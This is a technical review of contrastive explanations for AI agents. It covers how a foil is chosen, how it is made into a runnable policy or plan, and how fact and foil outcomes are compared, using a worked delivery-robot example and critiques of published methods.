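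Scoring models by whether they match the most popular answer hides how much people disagree. Cross-entropy takes the whole spread of answers into account, and lower scores are better. Using one half of the human participants to predict the other half gave a score of 0.86, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75. All four models did worse than a program that gave each option a probability of one third, which would score 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). This is probably because the models gave the same letter nearly every time, and cross-entropy heavily penalises giving a very low probability to an answer that many people chose.

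The models' expectations were also less closely related to their choice of foil than people's were. Hindsight expectation accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choice among people, 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama-3.1-70B, and 3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil.

Newer models exist, and nobody appears to have published the same test on them. The four models tested had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to reason about what the questioner might have expected. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest allowing that reasoning in future tests. The scores may therefore date quickly, but the advice to add "rather than the tunnel" should last longer, because those four words remove the guesswork for any listener.

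### Five rules for an agent

Users will not always follow that advice, so an agent needs a rule for when they do not. The rules below differ mainly in what information they require. Suppose again that the robot's user asks "why did you take the bridge?" and has the tunnel in mind.

| Rule | What it requires | Foil at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| The user names the foil | A fuller question | Tunnel |
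| Second-best action | Action values | Wait |
| Every valid foil | A list of alternatives | Wait and tunnel |
| Predicted foil | Information about what users expect | Tunnel, if the prediction is right |
| Clarifying question | One more exchange with the user | Tunnel |

### The user names the foil

The simplest rule is to require a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" and take Q as the foil. Van der Waa and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning agents. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) applies a similar idea to planners, programs that work out a whole sequence of actions in advance. The user's question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem, which is called *model restriction*. Winikoff also recommends that users name the foil, because he suspects that some participants in his study had a different alternative in mind from the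 one his explanations assumed.

An agent can also use a named foil to infer what the user does not know. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to base to recharge before collecting a rock sample. The operator asks why it did not go straight to the rock. The rover has no information about how much the operator knows about its batteries and storage, but it has a set of simplified versions of its own model, each leaving out some facts.

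The operator presumably believes the plan would work, so the method keeps only the simplified models in which it would. Then it searches for the smallest set of missing facts that would rule out the plan, even for the least informed operator who could have proposed it. Here, the fact that sampling a rock requires a battery level above 75% is enough. The explanation can leave out the rover's storage, even if the operator knows nothing about that either.

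This works only if the operator's understanding is incomplete rather than wrong. An operator who believed the rover could recharge at the rock would not fit any of the simplified models. The rule also depends on users doing something they often don't do. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people usually include the foil in a request for an explanation unless it is obvious from the context, but a robot may not be able to identify a foil that is obvious to the person asking.

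### The second-best action

A reinforcement learning agent that learns action values can find a foil without any help from the user. It takes the action with the highest value among those it did not choose:

f = the action a ≠ π(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

At the junction, the rule selects waiting (13) over the tunnel (12) as the foil, and the robot answers that it took the bridge because waiting would have scored one point less. This is true, but it doesn't mention the tunnel.

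The same mistake is likely wherever an agent can stand still or step aside and then carry on. Q allows only one departure from the policy, so an action that wastes a step and changes nothing else has almost the same value as the best one, which makes it a likely foil. Agents with many similar actions have a related problem. For a car that can turn its wheel by any angle, the second-best action may be turning it one degree less.

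The rule also makes choices look as unimportant as possible. Amitai and colleagues judge how much a decision matters by estimating how much value the agent would lose by following the foil, and the second-best action always has the smallest loss. Measured in action values, that loss is 1 point for waiting and 2 for the tunnel. Because action values are usually estimates, a small error can also swap the second-best and third-best actions and change the explanation completely.

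The second-best action is a reasonable foil for a developer who wants to know what the agent nearly did, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user expected, because the calculation that picks it uses no information about the user.

### Answering for every foil at once

An agent can avoid choosing a foil by giving an answer that covers every plausible one. Winikoff does this for belief-desire-intention agents. Intuitively, he counts a foil as valid if it is an action that the agent did not take but could have taken in place of the action being explained. Checking this exactly would mean searching every sequence of actions the agent might have followed, so he uses a simpler test on the goal-plan tree.

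Call the fact X and the possible foil F. The test requires a goal above both that the agent can achieve in alternative ways, with X and F on different branches below it. Each must also be a possible first action on its branch.

In the coffee example, the agent's choice to get its own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil, because the agent would have to go there first. Going to the kitchen has no valid foils, because the agent gets a card before it goes there and has by then already chosen kitchen coffee.

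Winikoff then works out the contrastive explanation for each valid foil and joins them:

E(X/?) = the union of E(X/f) over all valid foils f

E(X/f) is the set of reasons why the agent did X rather than f. When the question leaves out the foil, a question mark replaces f, and the answer includes every reason relevant to at least one valid foil. If the user had a valid foil in mind, the answer therefore includes the reasons for that contrast.

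This kind of safety can remove the whole benefit of a contrastive explanation. In the coffee example, the answer for the shop already contains all six reasons, so the union is the complete explanation, which the contrast was meant to shorten. One foil that branches off near the top of the tree is enough to restore nearly all the reasons. The union stays short only when all the valid foils branch off further down, as they would for a minor choice in the middle of a plan.

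For the robot, the union covers both waiting and the tunnel. The explanation is that the robot lost no point by waiting, and that the bridge was shorter by enough to justify the risk of damage. The user gets the right answer and one irrelevant remark. This is a minor problem with two foils, but the number of irrelevant remarks grows with the number of actions.

Planning researchers have a different way to cover every foil, which starts from the user's beliefs rather than the agent's options. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the subject, describes it as *model reconciliation*. The agent has a model of the task, which lists what each action requires, does and costs. The user has a model too, which may be wrong. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the agent's plan the best one in it:

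C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here π* is the agent's plan, M̂ is the user's model after the corrections, C is the cost of a plan and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Once the equation holds, no alternative the user can think of looks better than the agent's plan, so the explanation covers every foil without identifying any of them.

The book's example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm before it moves. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, and sees the tucking as a wasted step. Once told that moving requires a tucked arm, the person can see that the robot's plan is the shortest one that works.

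This can still produce more information than the user needs. Suppose the junction user believes that the tunnel takes only 4 steps and that the bridge becomes safe if the robot waits a moment. In the user's model, the tunnel is worth 16 points, waiting 15 and the bridge 14. The robot has to correct both beliefs to make the bridge the best option. If the user names the tunnel, the robot has to correct only the first belief, because the equation is replaced by the weaker requirement that the agent's plan is at least as good as the foils the user named.

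Sreedharan and colleagues measured how explanations grow with the number of foils. They used five standard planning domains, with 30 problems in each, and gave their program one, two or four foils to rule out. A single missing fact was enough to rule out one foil in every domain, while the shortest explanation for four foils averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 facts. In the rover domain, going from one foil to four raised the number of changes these facts required to the user's model from about 4 to 11, and the time an exhaustive search took to find the shortest explanation from 8 seconds to 204. All the foils were plans that could not work. The figures do not cover foils that work but cost more, such as the tunnel, which need a comparison of costs.

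*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) suggests that an agent could estimate the few plans the user most likely expected and explain why its own is better than those, rather than defend it against all others. To do this, the agent needs a way to predict what users expect.

### Predicting what the user expected

Predictions can come from the situation or from data about people. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* uses the situation. Its setting is an office with automatic lights and other devices, which follow rules such as "if the meeting room is occupied, turn the status light orange". When someone asks about a device, the program looks for the rule that the person probably expected to apply. It scores each candidate on four clues:

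- how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that did apply
- whether the person asking wrote it
- how often it has applied recently
- how often the system has explained it before

To measure how similar two rules are, the program divides the number of conditions they share by the number of distinct conditions across both. Suppose a fan turns on when the room is above 25°C and someone is there, and the air conditioning turns on under the same conditions if it is also summer. The rules share two of the three conditions, so their similarity is 2/3.

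In the main example, Alice sees people leaving a meeting and wonders why the status light is still orange. She expected green, which means the room is free, but a few people have stayed behind. The program leaves out the rules that would also have turned the light orange and compares the remaining three.

| Rule | Similarity | Alice wrote it | Times applied | Times explained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
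| Room free: green | 0.333 | Yes | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
| Closing time: off | 0 | Yes | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Rain at lunch: blue | 0 | No | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |

The final score comes from a standard method for decisions with several criteria. After putting the columns on a common scale, the program imagines an ideal rule with the best value in every column and a worst rule with the worst value in every column. It then calculates how far each real rule is from both:

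score = d(worst) / (d(worst) + d(ideal))

The rule for a free room has the highest score, so green becomes the foil, and the system explains that the light is orange instead of green because its sensors detect that the room is occupied. Later in the comparison, Bob asks about the same orange light at lunchtime. He wrote the rule that turns the lights blue when rain is due, and it is raining, so blue becomes the foil. The fact, an orange light, is the same in both cases, but the foil depends on who is asking and when.

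Alice's example also fits what Besch and Gerstenberg found about people. The closing-time rule applies most often, so a program that used frequency alone would have inferred that she expected the light to be off in the middle of the working day. Frequency measures prior expectation, since it is the same whatever has just happened. Similarity is the only one of the four clues that depends on the event, so it is the closest the program comes to hindsight. The program weights all four equally, but if Besch and Gerstenberg's result carries over to offices, similarity should probably get more weight.

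When the user expects something and nothing happens, the program has no event to compare with and has to use the other three clues. If a device reports an error, the program treats the last rule that applied to that device as the one the user expected.

The evidence for this method is thin. The designers tried it on four cases they wrote themselves, with the user's expectation decided in advance, and they made up the numbers for how often the rules had applied. They did not test it on real users. The program also cannot select a deleted rule, though a user who doesn't know about the deletion might well expect that rule to apply.

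The other source of predictions is data about what people choose. Buçinca and colleagues, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), train a model on laypeople's decisions and use the wrong answer that it rates most likely as the foil. For the robot, suppose that records of earlier users show that 60% expect the bridge, 35% the tunnel and 5% a wait. The bridge is the most common expectation, but a user who expected the bridge would have little reason to ask about it. If we leave those users out, the probability of each remaining foil f is

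P(f) / (1 − P(bridge))

which gives 0.35 / 0.40, or about 88%, for the tunnel and about 12% for waiting. The robot should answer as though the user had said "rather than the tunnel".

This calculation captures only part of what people seem to do in hindsight. It removes the fact from the list but leaves the user's other expectations unchanged, whereas readers also changed their beliefs about Sally when she opened the window. A user who sees the robot hurry over a risky bridge may conclude that the parcel is urgent, which makes waiting even less likely to be the foil. A prediction from past users will also be wrong for anyone unlike them, such as the new owner who doesn't know that the tunnel exists.

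### Asking the user

When no foil stands out, the robot can ask, "Did you expect me to take the tunnel, or to wait?" A short reply identifies the foil, and the robot needs no model of the user. But it still needs one of the other rules to draw up a short list of options to offer. If the list leaves out what the user had in mind, the user may pick the nearest option. A robot that answered every "why?" with another question would soon become tiresome, so it makes sense to ask only when two foils are about equally likely and call for different answers.

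*RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface for users who give only part of a foil, such as two or three of the actions they expected. The system first explains why the foil would not work. It then treats those actions as a sign of unstated preferences and suggests revised plans. One method is to find a workable plan that keeps as many of the user's actions as possible. Reacting to a concrete suggestion is often easier than describing an entire alternative. But someone who wanted to know only why the original plan was better may have no use for a new one.

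The robot can also guess the foil and state it in the answer, as in "I took the bridge rather than the tunnel because it takes 4 steps rather than 8." Gijsbers recommends this form for contrastive answers, and it lets a user who meant a different foil say so. If the robot said only "Because it takes 4 steps," it would be relying on the same guess, but a user who had expected it to wait could not tell that the robot had misunderstood the question. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also allows for a conversation in several rounds, in which the user responds to an explanation by raising another foil.

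## Turning the foil into an action or policy that can be run

In van der Waa and colleagues' example, the user asks why the agent doesn't go right until it hits a wall and then go up. To find out what this foil would have led to, the agent has to simulate it, which requires an action for every state the foil might reach. The user's question supplies only some of these actions. It doesn't cover what to do after going up or if the monster gets in the way. Moves in this grid also occasionally don't go as intended, so the agent can land on a tile the user never thought about.

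The word "wall" needs translating too, because the agent's state contains only coordinates and a few facts about neighbouring tiles. Van der Waa and colleagues train classifiers to recognise features such as a wall on the agent's right. The simulation also needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state. If no model is available, Van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning one from experience. A learned model is probably least accurate in places the agent has rarely visited, and foils often lead there because they consist of actions the agent doesn't normally take.

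### Forcing one action

The simplest way to run a foil is to make the agent take one different action, f, and then let it follow its usual policy:

a₀ = f, then aᵢ = π(sᵢ) for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Amitai and colleagues simulate foils in this way. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system that answers questions about an agent in ordinary language. They observe that earlier counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning typically change a single time step. Changing a single step requires no new training, and the action value Q(s, f) already measures the result.

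Forcing one action works well for the tunnel, because that action commits the robot to the whole route. But after a forced wait, the policy still takes the bridge one step later, so the user learns only that waiting loses a point. The same problem occurs when an agent is forced to step left and then steps straight back.

The answer changes if the robot waits longer. If it waits k times before crossing the bridge, the value is 14 − k. Waiting once (13) is better than taking the tunnel (12), waiting twice is as good as the tunnel, and waiting three times (11) is worse. The question "why didn't you wait?" doesn't specify k, so whoever builds the foil decides whether waiting looks like the second-best option or the worst.

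### Adding a bonus to the agent's values

Van der Waa and colleagues wanted foils that could last for many steps. They keep the values the agent has learned, Q_t, and add a bonus, Q_I, for the actions the user asked about:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The agent then chooses actions from Q_f the same way it normally chooses from Q_t, which gives the foil policy. At the junction, the tunnel is 2 points behind the bridge, so it needs a bonus above 2, such as 2.5.

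| Action | Learned value Q_t | Bonus Q_I | Value for the foil policy Q_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Wait | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Tunnel | 12 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

With a bonus of only 1.5, the tunnel would reach 13.5, so the robot would take the bridge again and the explanation would compare the bridge with itself. The bonus only steers the robot, which earns no extra points in the tunnel, so the explanation should still compare the bridge's 14 with the tunnel's 12, not with 14.5.

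In the wall example, the bonus goes to "right" until the classifier detects a wall on the agent's right, and then to "up". Van der Waa and colleagues prefer a bonus to forcing the agent to take these actions because it lets the agent depart briefly from the user's suggestion if that allows it to follow the suggestion for longer. The agent also still selects actions in its own way, so the simulation is closer to how it would really behave.

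For instance, an agent that earns a bonus for going right might step around a trap and then continue right. This tests the user's idea fairly, but it can also hide why the agent avoided that row. If the trap was the reason, a foil that steps around it never falls in, so the comparison doesn't show the trap's effect.

The bonus fades as the agent moves away from the state s_t in which the user asked the question. For a later state sᵢ in the simulation, its weight is

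w(sᵢ, s_t) = exp(−(d(sᵢ, s_t) / σ)²)

where d is the distance between the two states. The weight starts at 1. If σ is 5 tiles, it falls to 0.37 at a distance of 5 tiles, 0.02 at 10 and 0.0001 at 15. The agent therefore begins with the user's suggestion and gradually returns to its own policy, and σ controls how far the suggestion reaches. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps, since the bonus has almost vanished by then.

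They describe two further settings. The first, ε, is a positive number that controls how strongly the foil policy prefers the user's action to the agent's own. The second, γ_f, is a separate discount factor for the bonuses, which controls how much future bonuses count. When γ_f is zero, the agent should take the suggested action wherever the bonus is still strong. When γ_f is near one, the agent may do something else if that leads to more chances to take the suggested action, as in the detour around the trap.

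### A problem with the printed formula

To obtain the bonuses, van der Waa and colleagues reward the user's action, a_f, in simulation and train Q_I on those rewards. Their formula, with γ for the agent's own discount factor and a_t for the action it originally chose, is

R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w(sᵢ, s_t) · [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

Their stated aim is for the user's action, with its bonus, to have a higher value than the agent's own choice:

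Q_f(s, a_f) > Q_t(s, π_t(s))

At the junction this requires a bonus above 2, but the printed formula gives zero, so the robot takes the bridge. The bracket contains the difference in immediate reward, which is −1 − (−1) = 0 because the first step has a reward of −1 on either route. This difference doesn't include the risk of damage or the number of steps remaining. Changing σ or ε can't help, because they only multiply the zero. Training doesn't help either, because a robot in the tunnel can only carry on, so there is no difference in reward there.

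The formula does worse when the foil's immediate reward is lower. In van der Waa and colleagues' grid, entering a forest tile carries a slightly larger penalty than entering open ground. Suppose the penalties are 3 points and 1 point, and a user asks why the agent doesn't go through the forest. The bracket is −3 − (−1) = −2, so with ε = 0.5, full weight and equal discount factors, the "bonus" is −3, which steers the agent away from the forest. Increasing ε should strengthen the foil, but here it makes the bonus more negative. Swapping the two terms in the bracket would correct the sign but still give zero at the junction.

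The discount factor causes another mismatch. Setting γ_f to zero should make the agent take the user's action, but it also makes γ_f / γ zero, so every bonus is also zero.

The printed formula therefore doesn't achieve the stated aim. One repair, which is not in the paper, is to calculate the bonus directly from the gap in action values:

Q_I(s, a_f) = w · [Q_t(s, π_t(s)) − Q_t(s, a_f)] · (1 + ε)

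For the tunnel, this gives 2(1 + ε) at the junction, which is above 2 for any positive ε. The agent then follows the user's suggestion wherever w(1 + ε) is greater than 1. With ε = 1, it does so up to a distance of about 0.83σ, so an agent that has to reach a wall ten tiles away needs a σ of just over 12. If σ is smaller, the agent returns to its own policy before it reaches the wall and never gets to the "then up" part of the question.

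The code van der Waa and colleagues used may differ from the method they published. Their only experiment was a survey of which example explanations people preferred, so it doesn't show whether foil policies built this way do what the user asked.

Even with the repair, a bonus large enough to make the robot wait once makes it wait forever, because the bonus is weighted by how far the robot has moved, and waiting leaves that distance unchanged. If the designer instead forces a single action, "wait" means a delay of one step. A compromise is to measure distance by the number of steps since the question. With σ = 5 and ε = 1, the robot would then wait five times and cross the bridge, for a value of 9.

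A foil policy can also start from a result instead of an action. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, mentions COUNTERPOL, a 2023 method by Deshmukh and colleagues. COUNTERPOL looks for the smallest change to a policy that would achieve a chosen return. It keeps the change small using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ. Suppose a robot takes the bridge on nine trips in ten and the tunnel on the tenth, for an average of 13.8 points. To average 13, it would have to use each route half the time. This could help a developer who wants to know what a better or worse agent would do differently, but it is less useful to someone who already wants to ask about the tunnel.

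### Letting a language model build the foil

Using a bonus still requires someone to translate the user's sentence into settings such as σ. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model to do this. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulation of four connected water tanks, in which a reinforcement learning agent controls two pumps to keep the lower two tanks at target levels. The agent sets the pump voltages every 20 seconds in an 8,000-second run, so changing one action would affect only 1 of 400 steps.

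A language model called the coordinator reads the question and chooses how to answer it. If the question proposes an alternative, the system can build the foil in three ways.

- It can hold an action over an interval. A user might ask why the agent doesn't set the pumps to 2.5 and 7.5 volts from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds, and the simulation then keeps them there for ten steps.
- It can change the agent's style. A user might ask for "more conservative" behaviour without giving any numbers.
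- It can write a new policy as a short program. A user might ask why the agent doesn't simply switch each pump between a high and a low voltage, depending on whether the water is above or below its target.

In Kim and colleagues' examples, the agent's own policy takes over again when the interval ends.

To change the style, the coordinator chooses a number α, which determines how quickly the foil's voltage a′ follows the agent's original voltage a:

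a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

Values of α between 0 and 1 make the foil conservative, and values above 1 make it aggressive. Suppose the agent raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts and keeps it there. With α = 0.3, the foil's voltage rises gradually to 4.6, 5.02 and then 5.31. With α = 1.5, it jumps to 7, falls to 5.5 and rises to 6.25. For "opposite" behaviour, the system uses a second formula that reverses the change from the starting voltage, so the pump drops to 2 volts instead of rising to 6.

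This is a neat way to handle vague words, but the formula alters a sequence of voltages that the agent chose for the original water levels, so the foil doesn't respond when its own actions change those levels. The method also works only for actions on a scale. No value of α turns the bridge into the tunnel, even though "be more conservative" is a natural way to ask for the tunnel.

The third option is more flexible because a program can react to the current state. One language model writes the code and the system runs it. If the code crashes, a second model, the debugger, suggests a fix. If it runs, a third model, the evaluator, checks whether the resulting actions match the request. In one case the evaluator rejected a program because it did not keep a pump at full power whenever the water was below the level the user had specified. The system stops after about ten attempts. It accepts only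 simple rules and refuses requests for more advanced controllers.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the agent with an on-off program for 200 seconds, the water levels diverged from those in the original run, then converged with them again after the agent resumed control. The agent's policy can therefore also undo the effects of a sustained foil, but by then those effects have had time to appear.

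Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions, 50 of which proposed an alternative. The other 40 asked which measurements had influenced the agent or what it expected to happen. The researchers ran the test ten times on each of four OpenAI models and counted how often the coordinator chose the right type of answer, with and without a few worked examples in its instructions.

| Model | Correct with examples | Correct without examples |
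|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of the request, such as times and voltages, correctly every time. Most errors involved changes of style. For example, "Keep the same action" could be a style, a fixed action or a policy.

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues had the system write programs for ten requests and repeated the set seven times. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with and without the debugger. The debugger reduced the average number of attempts and the number of failures. Without it, the system often got stuck on the same error, typically because the program handled lists of numbers of the wrong length.

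These results show that a language model can reliably do the translation for one well-described system, but they are weaker evidence that it builds the foil the user meant. Kim and colleagues generated the questions themselves, and they counted a program as a success if it ran and the evaluator, another language model, found no mismatch. Newer models would probably need fewer attempts to write working code, but a user who asks for "more conservative" behaviour might still not mean anything like α = 0.3.

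### Adding the foil as a constraint and planning again

A planner can build a foil using the same search that produced its original plan. To do this, the model restriction method from *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* combines the original planning problem, Π, with the constraint in the user's question, φ:

Π′ = Π × φ

Any plan that solves Π′ also solves Π and satisfies φ. The foil is therefore a complete plan that achieves the original goals. The system checks it against the original problem before showing it to the user.

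To require an action, the system adds the goal "this action has happened". To forbid one, it adds the goal "this action has not happened" and specifies that taking the action makes that goal false. Similar constraints can restrict an action to a period of time or put two actions in a different order. The planner doesn't need to change. After seeing the first alternative, a user can add more constraints and so arrive at a foil that they couldn't have described at the start.

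The researchers chose these types of constraint after showing 15 people three plans and collecting 168 questions about them. In 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out; in 35, why it used one action rather than another at a particular point; and in 17, why an action was missing. The most common foil therefore only rules out an action and leaves the planner to fill in the rest. If a planner controlled the delivery robot and the bridge were forbidden, it would return the best remaining plan, which uses the tunnel.

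Small differences in the wording of a question can matter a great deal. In the paper's main example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets in 20 minutes. Tom prepares the shelves while Jerry carries the pallets. A user who thinks Tom should collect the second pallet could ask about it in two ways.

- "Why doesn't Tom load the pallet?" requires a plan in which Tom loads it at some point. The planner finds one that takes 23.5 minutes.
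- "Why does Tom prepare the shelf rather than load the pallet?" replaces the action at that moment. No plan can then succeed, because both robots are holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't prepare a shelf while it is holding a pallet.

Loading the pallet adds 3.5 minutes if the planner can rearrange the earlier steps to prepare for the foil, but makes the task impossible if the system keeps every step before the replacement and replans only what comes after.

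A planner can also include the foil without changing the rest of the plan. If the question is why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, which neither pallet needs, the planner has him prepare it and then follow the original plan. The new plan takes 23 minutes and doesn't use the prepared shelf, so the added action is much like a single wait at the junction.

The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring the action to contribute to a goal. The planner produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again on the way to its destination. Each step was necessary given the others, but the plan would have worked without the detour. Ruling out all such detours would probably take a much longer search. The researchers point out that it might also be unhelpful, because some users only want to know whether the plan has room for an extra action.

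Planning again is usually fast. The researchers randomly generated 840 constrained problems from three standard planning domains and generally gave the planner three minutes for each. For every original problem, the median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds. However, the planner found no solution in time for 86 of the 840. Of these failures, 30 were among the 120 problems that forbade an action. That was more than for any other type of question, and people had asked this type most often.

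### When the search finds no alternative

A planner that runs out of time hasn't shown that the foil is impossible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies the same approach to systems that combine continuous change, such as movement, with discrete switches between modes. These planning problems are undecidable in general, so no procedure can settle all of them. Sarwar therefore adds a separate check that tries to prove, within fixed bounds, that no plan satisfies the user's constraint. If the proof succeeds, the agent can tell the user that the foil is impossible within those bounds. Otherwise it can only report that it found no plan.

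The nurse-scheduling program in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* blurs this distinction. The program tries to respect staffing rules and nurses' preferences, and receives penalty points when it breaks one. If a user asks why a nurse called Howard isn't working the day shift on 8 February, the program adds the constraint that he must work it, makes a new schedule and gives any new penalties as the reasons for the original schedule. In the new schedule, another nurse, Yanni, works a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers.

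The search for the best schedule didn't finish, so after five seconds the program used the latest one it had found. But it told the user that every schedule with Howard on the day shift would break a rule. There was also a note that other schedules might break different rules, but the search hadn't ruled out a schedule that broke none. The program could accurately have told the user that it had found a schedule with Howard on the day shift, and that this schedule put Yanni on nights.

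## Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Once the foil is in a runnable form, the agent can simulate both the fact and the foil from the same state and report how the two runs differ. Reporting is the hard part because a raw simulation is a list of coordinates and rewards, and its result depends partly on chance.

### Turning two runs into a sentence

Van der Waa and colleagues simulate the agent's own policy and the foil policy for the same number of steps. Two functions then translate the results into terms a user knows:

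k: S → C

t: C × A → Pr(O)

The function k describes a state using concepts such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". The function t takes that description and an action and gives the probability of each outcome, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. The developer chooses the concepts and outcomes in advance, and marks each outcome as good or bad so that the explanation can present it that way.

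Van der Waa and colleagues represent each run as a set of concepts and outcomes, which they call a path. They compare the two paths with one of two set operations. The relative complement, Path(fact) \ Path(foil), keeps what appears only in the fact's path. The symmetric difference, Path(fact) △ Path(foil), keeps what appears in either path but not both.

Suppose the delivery robot's developer counts a delivery within five steps as early and any other as late.

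| Set | Contents at the junction |
|---|---|
| Path of the fact | on the bridge, delivered, early |
| Path of the foil | in the tunnel, delivered, late |
| Relative complement | on the bridge, early |
| Symmetric difference | on the bridge, early, in the tunnel, late |

The relative complement gives "I will cross the bridge and arrive early." The symmetric difference gives "I will cross the bridge and arrive early, whereas in the tunnel I would arrive late." The second explanation has the form Gijsbers recommends, with a contrast in the answer as well as the question. Both explanations leave out the delivery, as Lipton's difference condition requires.

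The delivery drops out of the answer only if the program compares concepts one at a time. Van der Waa and colleagues define a path as a list of pairs, each with a description and an outcome. If the program applied that definition literally, "delivered from the bridge" and "delivered from the tunnel" would be different pairs, so the delivery would stay in the answer.

Sets also ignore quantities. A set records that the robot took a step but not how many it took, so without the concepts "early" and "late", the only difference would be the names of the routes. The developer therefore has to anticipate which quantities will matter and what thresholds to use for them.

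A more serious omission comes from how the method handles chance. To get a single run from a random environment, van der Waa and colleagues take the most probable next state at every step. On the bridge, that state never includes damage, so the answer leaves out the risk that probably made the user expect the tunnel. They mention that a Markov chain could instead keep all the possible states with their probabilities. The robot could then add that the bridge carries a 10% chance of damage.

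### Showing the runs side by side

Amitai and colleagues show both outcomes and leave the viewer to interpret the difference. Their program, COViz, runs a simulated car on a motorway. At each state it makes the car take its second-best action, lets the usual policy drive on, and records seven steps. It then returns the car to where it was and continues the original drive. In the video, a red rectangle marks the car that took the other action, starting on top of the original car and moving away as the two runs diverge. A video that is too short can end before the difference shows, while one that is too long mostly reflects later events that have little to do with the original choice.

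A drive has far too many steps for anyone to watch a video about each. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, describe a closely related method, Contrastive Highlights, which ranks the states and shows only the most important ones. COViz can rank states in the same way. Both measure the gap between the two runs by their last states:

Im(s) = |V(last state of the fact) − V(last state of the foil)|

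V, the value of a state, is the agent's estimate of the return it will get from there if it follows its policy. Amitai and colleagues simulated 200 drives for each agent and picked four moments from them, limiting how much the videos could overlap.

They also tried ranking states by the difference in action values. This picked out states where the car had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that it did so immediately, so the two runs looked almost identical. The last-state measure avoids this because, when the car returns to its path, both runs end in states with nearly the same value.

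Both papers describe the gap as an estimate of what the agent would lose by choosing the foil. The estimate is accurate only if the agent earns about the same rewards along the way in both runs, since the formula leaves those rewards out. At the junction, the result depends heavily on where the video stops.

| Steps shown | Value at the end, bridge | Value at the end, tunnel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
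| 3 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After four steps, the robot on the bridge has delivered its parcel and has nothing left to earn. The robot in the tunnel still expects 20 points, minus four for the remaining steps. The foil therefore ends in the more valuable state, but taking the absolute value hides this. Damage on the bridge doesn't affect the gap, because it has already happened. Adding the rewards earned during the video would fix the problem, giving an average of 14 for the bridge and 12 for the tunnel at all three lengths. The motorway has no destination, so the distortion is probably smaller there, but the measure still omits the rewards a car earns during the video.

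### Naming the rewards on each route

A video shows where each action leads but not which rewards account for the choice. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, recover that information with *influence predictors*. These are extra models, one for each source of reward, that learn alongside the agent without affecting what it does. The predictor for source c learns

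U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from that source alone, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers. U_c therefore measures how much of that reward, good or bad, is within reach.

When a user suggests a different action, a simulator runs both routes. The program averages each predictor over the states on each route and links that predictor's source to the route with the higher average. It can leave out a source whose averages are similar on both routes. In the main example, an agent goes down around a wall although going up looks shorter. The explanation is "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The developer supplies the wording for each source, and "fear" means only that the average for the stairs is higher on the upward route.

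For tasks with many sources of reward, the program can consider only the action in question and the next five steps, and name the strongest influences within that span. A coffee-making robot might explain that it would have to wash the nearby cup, whereas one from the cupboard is clean.

The delivery robot has three sources of reward. The predictor for steps needs a discount, because a robot that waits forever collects an unlimited number of step penalties. The averages below use γ = 0.9 and assume that any damage occurs on the second step.

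| Source | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 17.2 | 14.9 |
| Damage | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Steps | 3.9 | 4.1 |

If the program treats the averages for steps as similar, it outputs that the bridge brings the robot closer to delivery but has a higher risk of damage. That describes the choice fairly, but the scores behind it are odd. The tunnel scores 0.23 for damage even though nothing can damage the robot there, because the prediction at the junction includes damage the robot could still suffer by taking the bridge. The tunnel is twice as long, yet its score for steps is barely higher, because averaging over a route removes most of the effect of its length. The scores also don't add up to the robot's 2-point preference for the bridge, so readers can't tell from them whether a quicker delivery outweighs the risk.

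### The expected outcome and the outcome with the same luck

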